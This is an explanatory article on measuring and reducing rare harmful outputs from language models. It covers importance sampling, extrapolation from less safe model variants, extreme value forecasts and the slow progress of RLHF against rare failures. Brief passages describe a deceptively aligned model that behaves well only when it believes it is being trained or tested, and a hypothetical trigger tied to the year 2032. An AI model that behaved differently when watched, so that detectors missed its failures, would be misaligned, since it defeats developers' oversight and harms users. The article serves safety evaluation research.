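# Reducing the probability of rare harmful outputs in language models: adversarial training and its alternatives

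## Why do harmful outputs that almost never occur matter?

A language model is a program, built around a large neural network, that generates text one small piece at a time. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid abuse, fabrication and other harmful output, and current models mostly do. But a model can answer well throughout a safety test and still, once in a hundred thousand or a million uses, produce something its developer would never have allowed. Researchers have tried to make such outputs rarer by training the model on its own samples, by searching for inputs on which it fails and training it to behave well on them (adversarial training), and by working on the numbers inside the network. Most of the difficulty comes from how small the probability of a harmful output already is.

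A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0 it always picks the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the same input always gives the same output. Activations are the numbers the network computes between the input and the logits. A gradient is a list of slopes showing how much a quantity, such as one token's logit, would change if each part of the input or each of the network's adjustable weights changed slightly.

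### The failure rate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the probability in question as

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], for x drawn from D.

x is an input, and D is the input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. M(x) is the model's output. C is a detector that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. It may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or a second language model with grading instructions. A failure is an output for which C returns 1, and the expression above is the failure rate. At temperatures above 0, the probability accounts for randomness in the model's output as well as the draw of x.

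A low failure rate can arise in two ways. If r(x) is the chance that the model fails on input x, the failure rate is the average of r(x) over D. An average of one in a million may mean that one input in a million always produces a failure and the rest never do, or that every input produces a failure one time in a million. Wu and Hilton study rare inputs and run their models at temperature 0, where r(x) is either 0 or 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the request fixed and study rare outputs. Real models presumably fail in both ways, and a test can easily miss one of them. Repeating a single question won't find the rare inputs that cause failures, and testing at temperature 0 won't find rare outputs.

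A model's failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs D over which it is measured, a point Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports OpenAI figures for GPT-5.4 on a filtered slice of real ChatGPT traffic and on a test set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Disallowed violent content appeared in 13.7 of every 100,000 turns of real use and in 16.9% of the test answers, a more than thousandfold difference. For hateful content, the figures were 39.0 per 100,000 and 5.7%, so it was more common than violent content in real use but less common on the test set. Extremist content appeared in 4.6 of every 100,000 real turns but never on the test set.

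### From a rate to a count

If a model fails once in a million queries on average and answers a million queries a day, we should expect one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, on a given day and 99.9% over a week. (Angell and colleagues use the same example, but in a footnote they equate the chance with the expected count, which is a fair approximation only when the count is well below one.) People now send language models billions of queries a day, and at the same failure rate, each billion would produce about a thousand failures.

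Whether a thousand failures are tolerable depends on how harmful each one is. A thousand rude replies would be a nuisance. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about behaviour that must never occur even once. Its running example is an engineering assistant that might suggest an action causing large-scale harm, for which a rate of one in a million is far too high. The research group would call a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable, but not catastrophic in this sense.

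Ordinary testing requires impractically many trials to confirm rates this low. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand such trials are consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which at a million queries a day is 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and the tester has to repeat them for each new version of the model. Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical treatments, gives the 3/n rule but first raises the question of how thorough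 the search for adverse effects was, which applies equally to tests of language models.

A test with no failures also can't show which of two very safe models is safer. Wu and Hilton note that when the failure rate is well below 1/n, where n is the number of samples tested, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

OpenAI's practice gives an idea of how rare a behaviour a company with plenty of data and computing power can detect. Williams and colleagues take real conversations, replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and grade the result. After release, they check the forecast against a sample of real traffic. With about 700,000 sampled items, they estimate that the lowest incidence at which they could reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour is roughly 0.003%. The 3/n rule alone would give 0.0004%. Their threshold is higher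 because they assume that auditors need ten examples to reliably recognise something new, and they allow for as many as ten new kinds at once. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the floor for measuring a behaviour at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

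### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how often models that look safe in a quick test have small but real failure rates on particular requests. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and gave them to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. None of the requests used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Each model gave one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 more at temperature 1. A small language model that the benchmark's creators had trained for grading scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted 0.75 or above as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

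| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the number of requests it failed on rose from one to 56. More samples can also change how the models rank. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but on more past about a thousand samples per request. Anyone choosing between those two based on a quick test could well have picked the worse one for heavy use.

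In the right-hand column, a request counts once whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or half of them were, so the column is not a failure rate. D here also consists entirely of requests for harmful things, which most users do not make. But a request with no harmful answer in 10,000 tries may still be unsafe, because with a true rate of one in a million, that many tries would produce no harmful answers 99% of the time.

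### What the detector gets wrong

An output counts as a failure if the detector C flags it, so detector errors make the failure rate differ from the rate of real harm. When harmful outputs are rare, most of the measured failures can be false alarms. Suppose one output in a million is harmful and the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Then about 99 of every 100 flagged outputs are false alarms.

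Counting requests with at least one harmful answer makes this worse, because a single false alarm is enough for a request to count. At that same error rate of one in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each, which is uncomfortably close to the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Published checks of language models used as detectors find error rates far above one in 10,000, though the checks covered other detectors and other material. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio models, human annotators found that the detector had flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), on AI agents with long-term memory, also reports more false alarms than misses, with 112 false alarms and 2 misses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), misses were more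 common, and the detector missed 26 harmful answers in a sample of 270 and wrongly flagged about 10.

Error rates like these cannot have applied throughout the repeated-sampling study, or every model would have scored close to 100%. For 82% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, the detector flagged none of 10,000 answers, which puts a rough ceiling on the false-alarm rate. If every harmless answer were equally likely to trigger a false alarm, whichever model wrote it, the rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, and false alarms would explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But they may not be equally likely, because answers that sound cooperative but contain little of use are harder to grade than flat refusals, and some models may write more of them than others. For example, one Llama-3.1-8B answer that scored 0.75 opened by offering "general information" on how a fake passport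 is produced. It therefore seems safe to conclude that these models have small, nonzero failure rates on many harmful requests, but not to rely on the exact percentages. People could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by reading a sample of the flagged answers.

As models improve, harmful outputs that the detector misses become the greater worry. The Alignment Research Center expects the detector for a very capable model to be a weaker model that people have more reason to trust. The estimated failure rate can still distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one if this detector has even a small chance of recognising each kind of harmful action. But there may be harmful actions it has no chance of recognising. A deceptively aligned model, which has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested, could take only those actions and keep its estimated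 failure rate at zero.

### When the inputs change

So far we have assumed that the input distribution D is fixed. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training or testing. Because the failure rate is the average of r(x) over D, it can jump without any change to the model. Suppose one kind of input always produces a failure and makes up a billionth of the test distribution. If it grows to one percent of real traffic, the failure rate rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred.

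*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on this problem, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Almost nothing in today's traffic would trigger harmful behavior, but nearly all traffic in 2032 might.

People can also make rare failures common. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, others can copy it, and an input that random testing would almost never have produced becomes common. Even rewording a request without trying to break the model can make failure much more likely. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, with instructions to paraphrase but not to attack. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of the 25 rewordings. Those estimates came from importance sampling, which draws answers from a more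 failure-prone version of the model and corrects for the difference. Plain sampling also showed a large increase. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. A typical rewording has less effect than the worst of 25.

Ordinary changes in what people ask seem to have a much milder effect. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's period and from its own, and compared the rates. If the change in conversations had been the only source of error in their forecasts, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They caution that this doesn't show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do or which tools they have. It is also weak evidence about attackers, who may put more resources into searching for inputs that cause harmful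 outputs than the developer did, as the Alignment Research Center points out.

### Why not screen every output?

If a detector for harmful outputs is fast and needs little compute, a developer can run it on everything the model produces and withhold whatever it flags. This blocks every output the detector recognises as harmful, but not the harmful outputs it misses. It also blocks some harmless outputs. On a service with a million queries a day, a detector that flags one harmless answer in a hundred would block about 10,000 good answers daily.

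For the most serious harms, the detector may be slow and need a lot of computation. The Alignment Research Center has in mind a detector that would run for longer than the model it checks, query that model about each part of a proposed action, and run experiments to test the answers. A developer could run such a detector on a sample of outputs during training and testing, but perhaps not on every output after deployment. Withholding an output can also be dangerous if the model is in the middle of a high-stakes task and has no safe fallback.

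## How can a failure rate be measured when ordinary sampling finds nothing?

Naive sampling draws cases from the original distribution and counts failures. If the failure rate is P, the relative error after n draws (the standard deviation of the estimate, divided by P) is about 1/√(nP). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100/P draws. At one failure in a million, that is 100 million draws, nearly all of which produce harmless outputs that reveal little about the failures.

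Low probability estimation is the task of estimating a very low failure rate with far fewer samples than ordinary sampling would need. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Other methods measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare.

### Importance sampling

Let x be a case, which may be an input, an output or a pair of the two. Let p(x) be its probability under the original distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the sum over all cases

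P = Σ p(x) f(x).

Now choose another distribution q, the proposal, that gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

This is the average of w(x) f(x) over draws from q, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. To estimate it, a tester draws n cases from q, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly P.

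How far a single run is likely to be from P depends on the variance:

(1/n) · [ Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − P² ].

Each failure adds p(x)²/q(x) to the sum, so the variance is large if some failure is fairly likely under p but very unlikely under q. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, rewrite the variance in a way that separates two requirements on the proposal. If r is the share of the proposal's draws that are failures, the variance divided by P² equals

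(1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The term (1 − r)/r shrinks as failures become more common under the proposal. χ² is zero if the proposal produces different failures in the same proportions as the original distribution, and it grows as the proportions diverge. A perfect proposal would draw only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal P, so a single draw would be enough to measure it, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P.

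Suppose only one input, A, makes the model fail. It has probability 0.000001 under D and 0.1 under the proposal, so its weight is 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, A comes up about 100 times, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate. The relative error is √(9/1,000), a little under 10%. Naive sampling needs about 100 million draws for the same precision.

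### How it can fail silently

If another input, B, also fails and has probability 0.00001 under D but only 0.0000001 under the proposal, the true failure rate is 11 in a million, and B accounts for ten of the eleven. The chance that 1,000 draws from the proposal include B is about one in 10,000. In all other runs, the tester sees only A and estimates one in a million, which is eleven times too low. In the rare run that includes B, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 10%, about 9,000 times too high. The average over all runs still equals the true rate, although no single run gives an estimate close to it.

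A typical run also looks normal. The tester has about 100 failures, all with the same weight, and calculates a relative error of about 10%. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few samples carry most of the weight. For the failures in this run, it is 100, the highest value possible. Yang and colleagues point out that failures missed by the sample can make χ² arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high. Another check is whether the weights of all draws, including harmless ones, average 1, but leaving out B changes that average by only 0.00001.

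With B included, this proposal is worse than naive sampling. It would take over 800 million draws to reach a relative error of 10%, while naive sampling would take about nine million.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of error in a real model. They had a small story-writing model continue a prompt, and counted a story as a failure if a classifier gave it a toxicity score of at least 5. Two methods that rely on proposals gave estimates within 8% of the rate counted in about a million ordinary samples. They then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. The counted rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, but the two estimates were 58% and 61% too low. Stories with scores between 3 and 5 now counted as failures, but the proposals had been tuned to produce other stories.

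Entire answers are harder to handle than single inputs, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all of its tokens. If every token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the proposal, the whole answer is about 17,000 times more likely. Small differences between two models can therefore give some answers enormous weights and others weights near zero.

### A less safe version of the model

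Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed, so their cases are answers and p is the tested model's own distribution. (Wu and Hilton instead apply importance sampling to the input tokens.) For the proposal, Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the same model, which they make by shifting its activations while it runs. This takes no retraining, and the strength of the shift is adjustable. A stronger shift yields more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the weights more variable.

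They use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original model. The first is to mix the models, so that the probability of each next token is (1 − α) times the unsafe version's probability plus α times the original's. This ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can, and caps the ratio for any one token at 1/α. With α = 0.1, though, the cap over 20 tokens is 10^20, so mixing alone doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The second is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. From then on the ratio for every token is 1, so only the opening of the answer affects the weight. This suits refusals, which usually come in an answer's opening words.

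That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, α and the switching point. The researchers use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the settings φ that bring the proposal q_φ closest to the perfect one. They draw k answers with randomly chosen settings and then minimise

−(1/k) · Σ w(x_i) f(x_i) log q_φ(x_i).

Only harmful answers count in this sum, and those that are more likely under the original model get more weight. The method therefore favours settings that make the original model's own failures probable. The researchers tuned the settings on a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and used the same proposal for all 313.

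With 1,000 samples per request, importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with the rates counted in 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. The researchers also tested it on flattery and fabrication, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each and a new shift for each trait. Importance sampling did at least as well as naive sampling at every sample size, and it helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

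This is good evidence for rates down to about one in 10,000 but weak evidence for lower ones, because the comparison excluded every request with no failures among its 10,000 ordinary answers. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and when it is, the counted rate is at least ten times too high. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure rate at 5 in a trillion, with no count to compare it against. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, it estimated a rate of exactly zero, even though one of the 25 rewordings had an estimated rate of 14%. The zero may mean only that no sample from the proposal was harmful.

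The method assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original, and in roughly the same proportions. If it does not, a few samples may carry most of the total weight, or the estimate may change between repeated runs or when a different unsafe version is used. But these signs may not appear if the unsafe version misses some kind of failure entirely. A tester can look for such gaps by taking harmful answers from another source, such as user reports or red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model fail), and calculating their weights. This takes only one pass of each model over the text, and a weight far above the rest would reveal a failure that the unsafe version neglects. The tester needs access to the model's internals and examples of the failure to build and tune the unsafe version, so the method cannot measure kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

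### Rates too low to count

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling at much lower rates by choosing events whose probabilities they could work out another way. Their main event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. At every step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token some probability. Adding these probabilities until the token appears, then averaging the totals over runs, gives the probability of the event, even if the token never appears in any run. This gave them reliable reference values down to one in a billion. At that rate, counting occurrences would have taken about 100 billion runs for a relative error of 10%.

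One proposed method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including the computation for training. Individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million adjustable weights, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs. The larger of the two models tested had 2.6 billion weights.

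These results show that importance sampling can work at rates of one in a billion, at least when the event is simple. It's easy to train a model towards using a given word, because the word's probability is available at every step. No such number is available for a harmful plan, so the tester has to find a substitute to train on. If the substitute covers only some of the ways to fail, training makes those failures common but can leave the others as neglected as input B.

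Liu and colleagues do without a proposal model. They draw every token from the original model but use more computation on promising beginnings. Their weighted ensemble method keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, each with a weight. At regular intervals, a program groups these answers, using the model's activations early on and the detector's score later. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is unbiased regardless of how the program forms the groups. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold to 3, the estimates from versions that used activations were within about 2% of the counted rate.

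The savings are smaller, however. For a story prompt with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best versions of weighted ensemble needed half as many samples as naive sampling. Grouping by the detector's score alone needed more than twice as many as naive sampling, and 91% of runs with random groups found no failure. Weighted ensemble still depends on the original model taking the first steps towards a failure by chance.

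Liu and colleagues report that their method has smaller errors than that of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but this comparison is not very informative. On one request about disinformation, Liu and colleagues' version of the unsafe proposal gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original model, even though the proposal was meant to give them more often.

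*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another alternative, which gradually modifies sampled texts to favour those with unusual scores. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they calculate no weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models in between by blending the logits of the two at each token:

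blended logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (less safe logits).

At α = 0 this is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The researchers observed that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, once the rate is below about 50%. So they measure the rate at values of α where failures are common, fit a line and extend it to α = 1. For example, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, it would be falling tenfold with each 0.1 increase in α, and the forecast for the original model would be one in 100,000.

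The program starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step, until at least half comply with the request. It then moves back up, drawing between 13 and 100 answers per step, and stops when none comply. If fewer than two values of α yield any compliant answers, it uses a default of one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1% of prompts.

The researchers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They kept the prompts that the model never complied with in 100 answers, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Logit Path Extrapolation told the two groups apart as well as naive sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer answers.

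They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the group with failures receives a higher estimate than one from the group without. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change it. The thirtyfold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier prompts, and the researchers give no overall figure for how close the estimated rates are to the true ones. The grouping is also noisy, because a prompt with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 100,000 answers.

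Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method outperforms importance sampling. But the version of importance sampling they tested drew whole answers directly from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. It is still unclear which method would perform better when each is at its best.

The method's main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α. Blending logits makes the log of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities change linearly, but the failure rate combines many tokens and many answers, so its logarithm may well curve. In the example above, if the logarithm fell only half as fast beyond α = 0.7, the true failure rate would be about 3 in 10,000, thirty times the forecast. A tester can check for this by fitting the line without the measurements closest to the original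 model and seeing whether it predicts them. The method would also miss a failure like B, which is less common in the unsafe model than in the original. The line would reflect only A, whose rate falls to one in a million, and the forecast would again be about eleven times too low.

### Forecasting the worst input

The methods for rare answers discussed so far deal with one request at a time, but a deployed model receives a huge variety of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test on m inputs to try to predict the highest failure chance among a much larger number, n. The failure chance r(x) is the probability that the model fails on input x. If the highest r(x) among 100 tested inputs is one in a million, the highest among 100,000 will probably be larger.

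They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that theirs is the Gumbel family. They first convert each r(x) into a score, s = −log(−log r(x)), which is higher for riskier inputs. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the share S(s) of inputs with a score above s satisfies, for high scores,

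log S(s) = a·s + b,

where a is negative. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n inputs, they set S(s) to 1/n, which gives s = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a failure chance.

For the worst of n inputs, −log r therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a failure chance of 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 inputs and 10^-1.8, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

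The researchers tested this method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written inputs for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

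The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2 orders of magnitude with 100 inputs to 1.3 with 1,000.

To save computation, most of these experiments replaced r(x) with the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. That probability can be computed without sampling, but it excludes every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per input and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst input was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. However, with so few answers per input, this experiment could detect only fairly common failures,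 and it covered at most 10,000 inputs. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure r(x) with less computation.

Angell and colleagues took up that idea, using their importance sampling estimates for a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst failure chance among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with r(x) no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were accurate, and this formula needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. But it can't predict a failure rate above the highest one observed, because F(τ) is 1 for any such τ, which makes the predicted chance zero. The task was also easier than predicting failure rates for entirely new requests, since a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

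Extrapolating past the observed data always depends on the assumed shape of the tail, and the data may not reveal a wrong choice. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, give an example of a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2. Fitting a normal distribution puts the chance of a value above 16.3 at about 4 in a million, while fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard choice in extreme value theory, makes it about 1,000 times higher. They also found that estimates from extreme value theory can need more samples than naive sampling for probabilities as low as one in a million. They studied heavier tails than the Gumbel family has and required errors below 10%, a much stricter standard than being within a factor of ten. Their results still show that ten points provide little evidence about which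 family is right.

A developer can test the Gumbel assumption by making a forecast from part of the data and comparing it with the rest, or by fitting the line to the top 20 scores instead of the top ten. If the forecast changes a lot, the test has probably not reached the region where the line is straight. Passing this check supports the forecast over the range of n that the data cover. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a service with billions of queries may need to forecast six or more orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000 queries.

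The forecast also assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same, so it can become invalid when attackers adapt to the model or users find new applications. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest r(x) in live traffic and updating the forecast as new data arrive. If the highest value repeatedly exceeds the forecast, that would suggest that the inputs have changed or that the tail is heavier than assumed.

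## Does training on a model's own samples drive rare failures down?

Companies already train models on their own outputs, which quickly removes common failures. Rare failures are harder to remove because, as a failure becomes rarer, it contributes less to each training step, and eventually the model stops producing examples of it to learn from.

### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they will prefer. The language model then answers many prompts, and the reward model gives each answer s a score r(s), its reward. Training adjusts the language model to raise the average reward.

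REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this last step, follows the gradient

E[ (r(s) − b) · ∇ log p(s) ], for s drawn from the model.

p(s) is the model's probability of writing s, and ∇ log p(s) is the change to the network that raises this probability fastest. b is a baseline, usually the average reward of the model's other answers to the same prompt. Answers that score above b become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely. More elaborate algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, work on the same principle.

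Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training on a model's own samples directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model produces that output during training. Otherwise, the probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the bad output resembles something that training has already discouraged.

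### Why progress slows down

A model with only two possible outputs shows how severe the slowdown can be. One output is a failure with probability P, and the other is a good answer whose reward is higher by Δ. Each has its own logit. The average reward is the good answer's reward minus ΔP. Its slope is −ΔP(1 − P) for the failure's logit and +ΔP(1 − P) for the good answer's, so training widens the gap between the logits at a rate of 2ΔP(1 − P). Widening the gap by a small amount lowers P by P(1 − P) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

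dP/dt = −2Δ · P²(1 − P)² ≈ −2ΔP² when P is small,

where t is the number of training steps times their size. One factor of P is there because a failure affects the average reward in proportion to how often it occurs. The other is there because the same change in logits makes a smaller absolute difference to a smaller probability.

The solution is P ≈ 1/(2Δt). Reducing P from one half to one in a thousand takes about 1,000/(2Δ) units of training. Reducing it further to one in a million takes another 999,000/(2Δ), about a thousand times as long.

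The slowdown comes from the choice of objective. If the program lowered log P instead of P, the slope for the failure's logit would be 1 − P, which stays close to 1 as failures become rare. Then dP/dt would be approximately −2P, and P would shrink exponentially, as e^(−2t). Every thousandfold reduction would take the same 3.5 units of training.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the slow rate holds more generally. Even with exact gradients, the gap between the average reward and the best possible average reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The paper also shows that adding a bonus for randomness makes convergence exponential, but the resulting policy still gives every output some probability. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the slow rate to any constant step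 size and shows that a suitable adaptive step size makes convergence exponential.

In the two-output example, the step size would have to grow in proportion to 1/P, which is hard to arrange when one network has to answer thousands of prompts. According to *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero if the rewards of the model's answers vary little. At a failure rate of one in a million, the standard deviation of the reward is only a thousandth of Δ. Common optimisers such as Adam do not correct for this automatically. They rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so the prompt still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

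All of this assumes an exact gradient, but the program has to estimate the gradient from samples. At P = 0.000001, with 250 answers in a batch, only about one batch in 4,000 would include a failure.

The two-output model probably underestimates how much training reduces some rare failures. A real network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so learning not to write one kind of insult may well make it avoid others that it never sampled. Training would do much less to reduce failures unlike anything in the training samples.

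### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The simplest remedy is to penalize low rewards more steeply, for example by subtracting a term that grows exponentially as the reward falls. In the two-output model this makes Δ larger, but P still falls as 1/t. For training to reduce P from one in a thousand to one in a million in the time it took to first reach one in a thousand, Δ would have to be about a thousand times larger. The few failures sampled would then cause huge, erratic updates. Zhao and colleagues note that steeper penalties usually also lower average performance.

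Another approach is to optimise only the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward among the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = E[ r | r ≤ q_α ],

where q_α is the cutoff for the worst fraction α. If P is below α in the two-output model, the worst outcomes include every failure plus some good answers, and CVaR equals the good answer's reward minus ΔP/α. This is the ordinary objective with Δ multiplied by 1/α. At α = 1%, P falls a hundred times faster, but still as 1/t.

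Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two problems with CVaR. The first is that the standard algorithm trains only on the worst α of episodes in each batch, and α is often between 1% and 5%, so it discards at least 95% of the data. They call the second "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze. The short route to the target passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment that averages twice the reward for reaching the target. The long route avoids the zone. In the worst 5% of early episodes, the agent has usually either met the guard or never reached the target, so the algorithm never learns from the episodes in which the agent took the long route.

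Their solution starts with α = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers it. It also samples difficult conditions more often using the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to tune their proposal. This works in a simulated maze, where the experimenters can control how often the guard appears. There is no obvious equivalent for a harmful answer that a language model writes by chance.

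*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the gradual schedule to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. The researchers trained them first on positive examples, then on whole batches, and then increasingly on the answers with the lowest rewards. The models did better than with ordinary RLHF, most clearly on the most negative or toxic prompts, and lost no average reward. But bad continuations of such prompts are common, so this is little evidence about failures that almost never occur.

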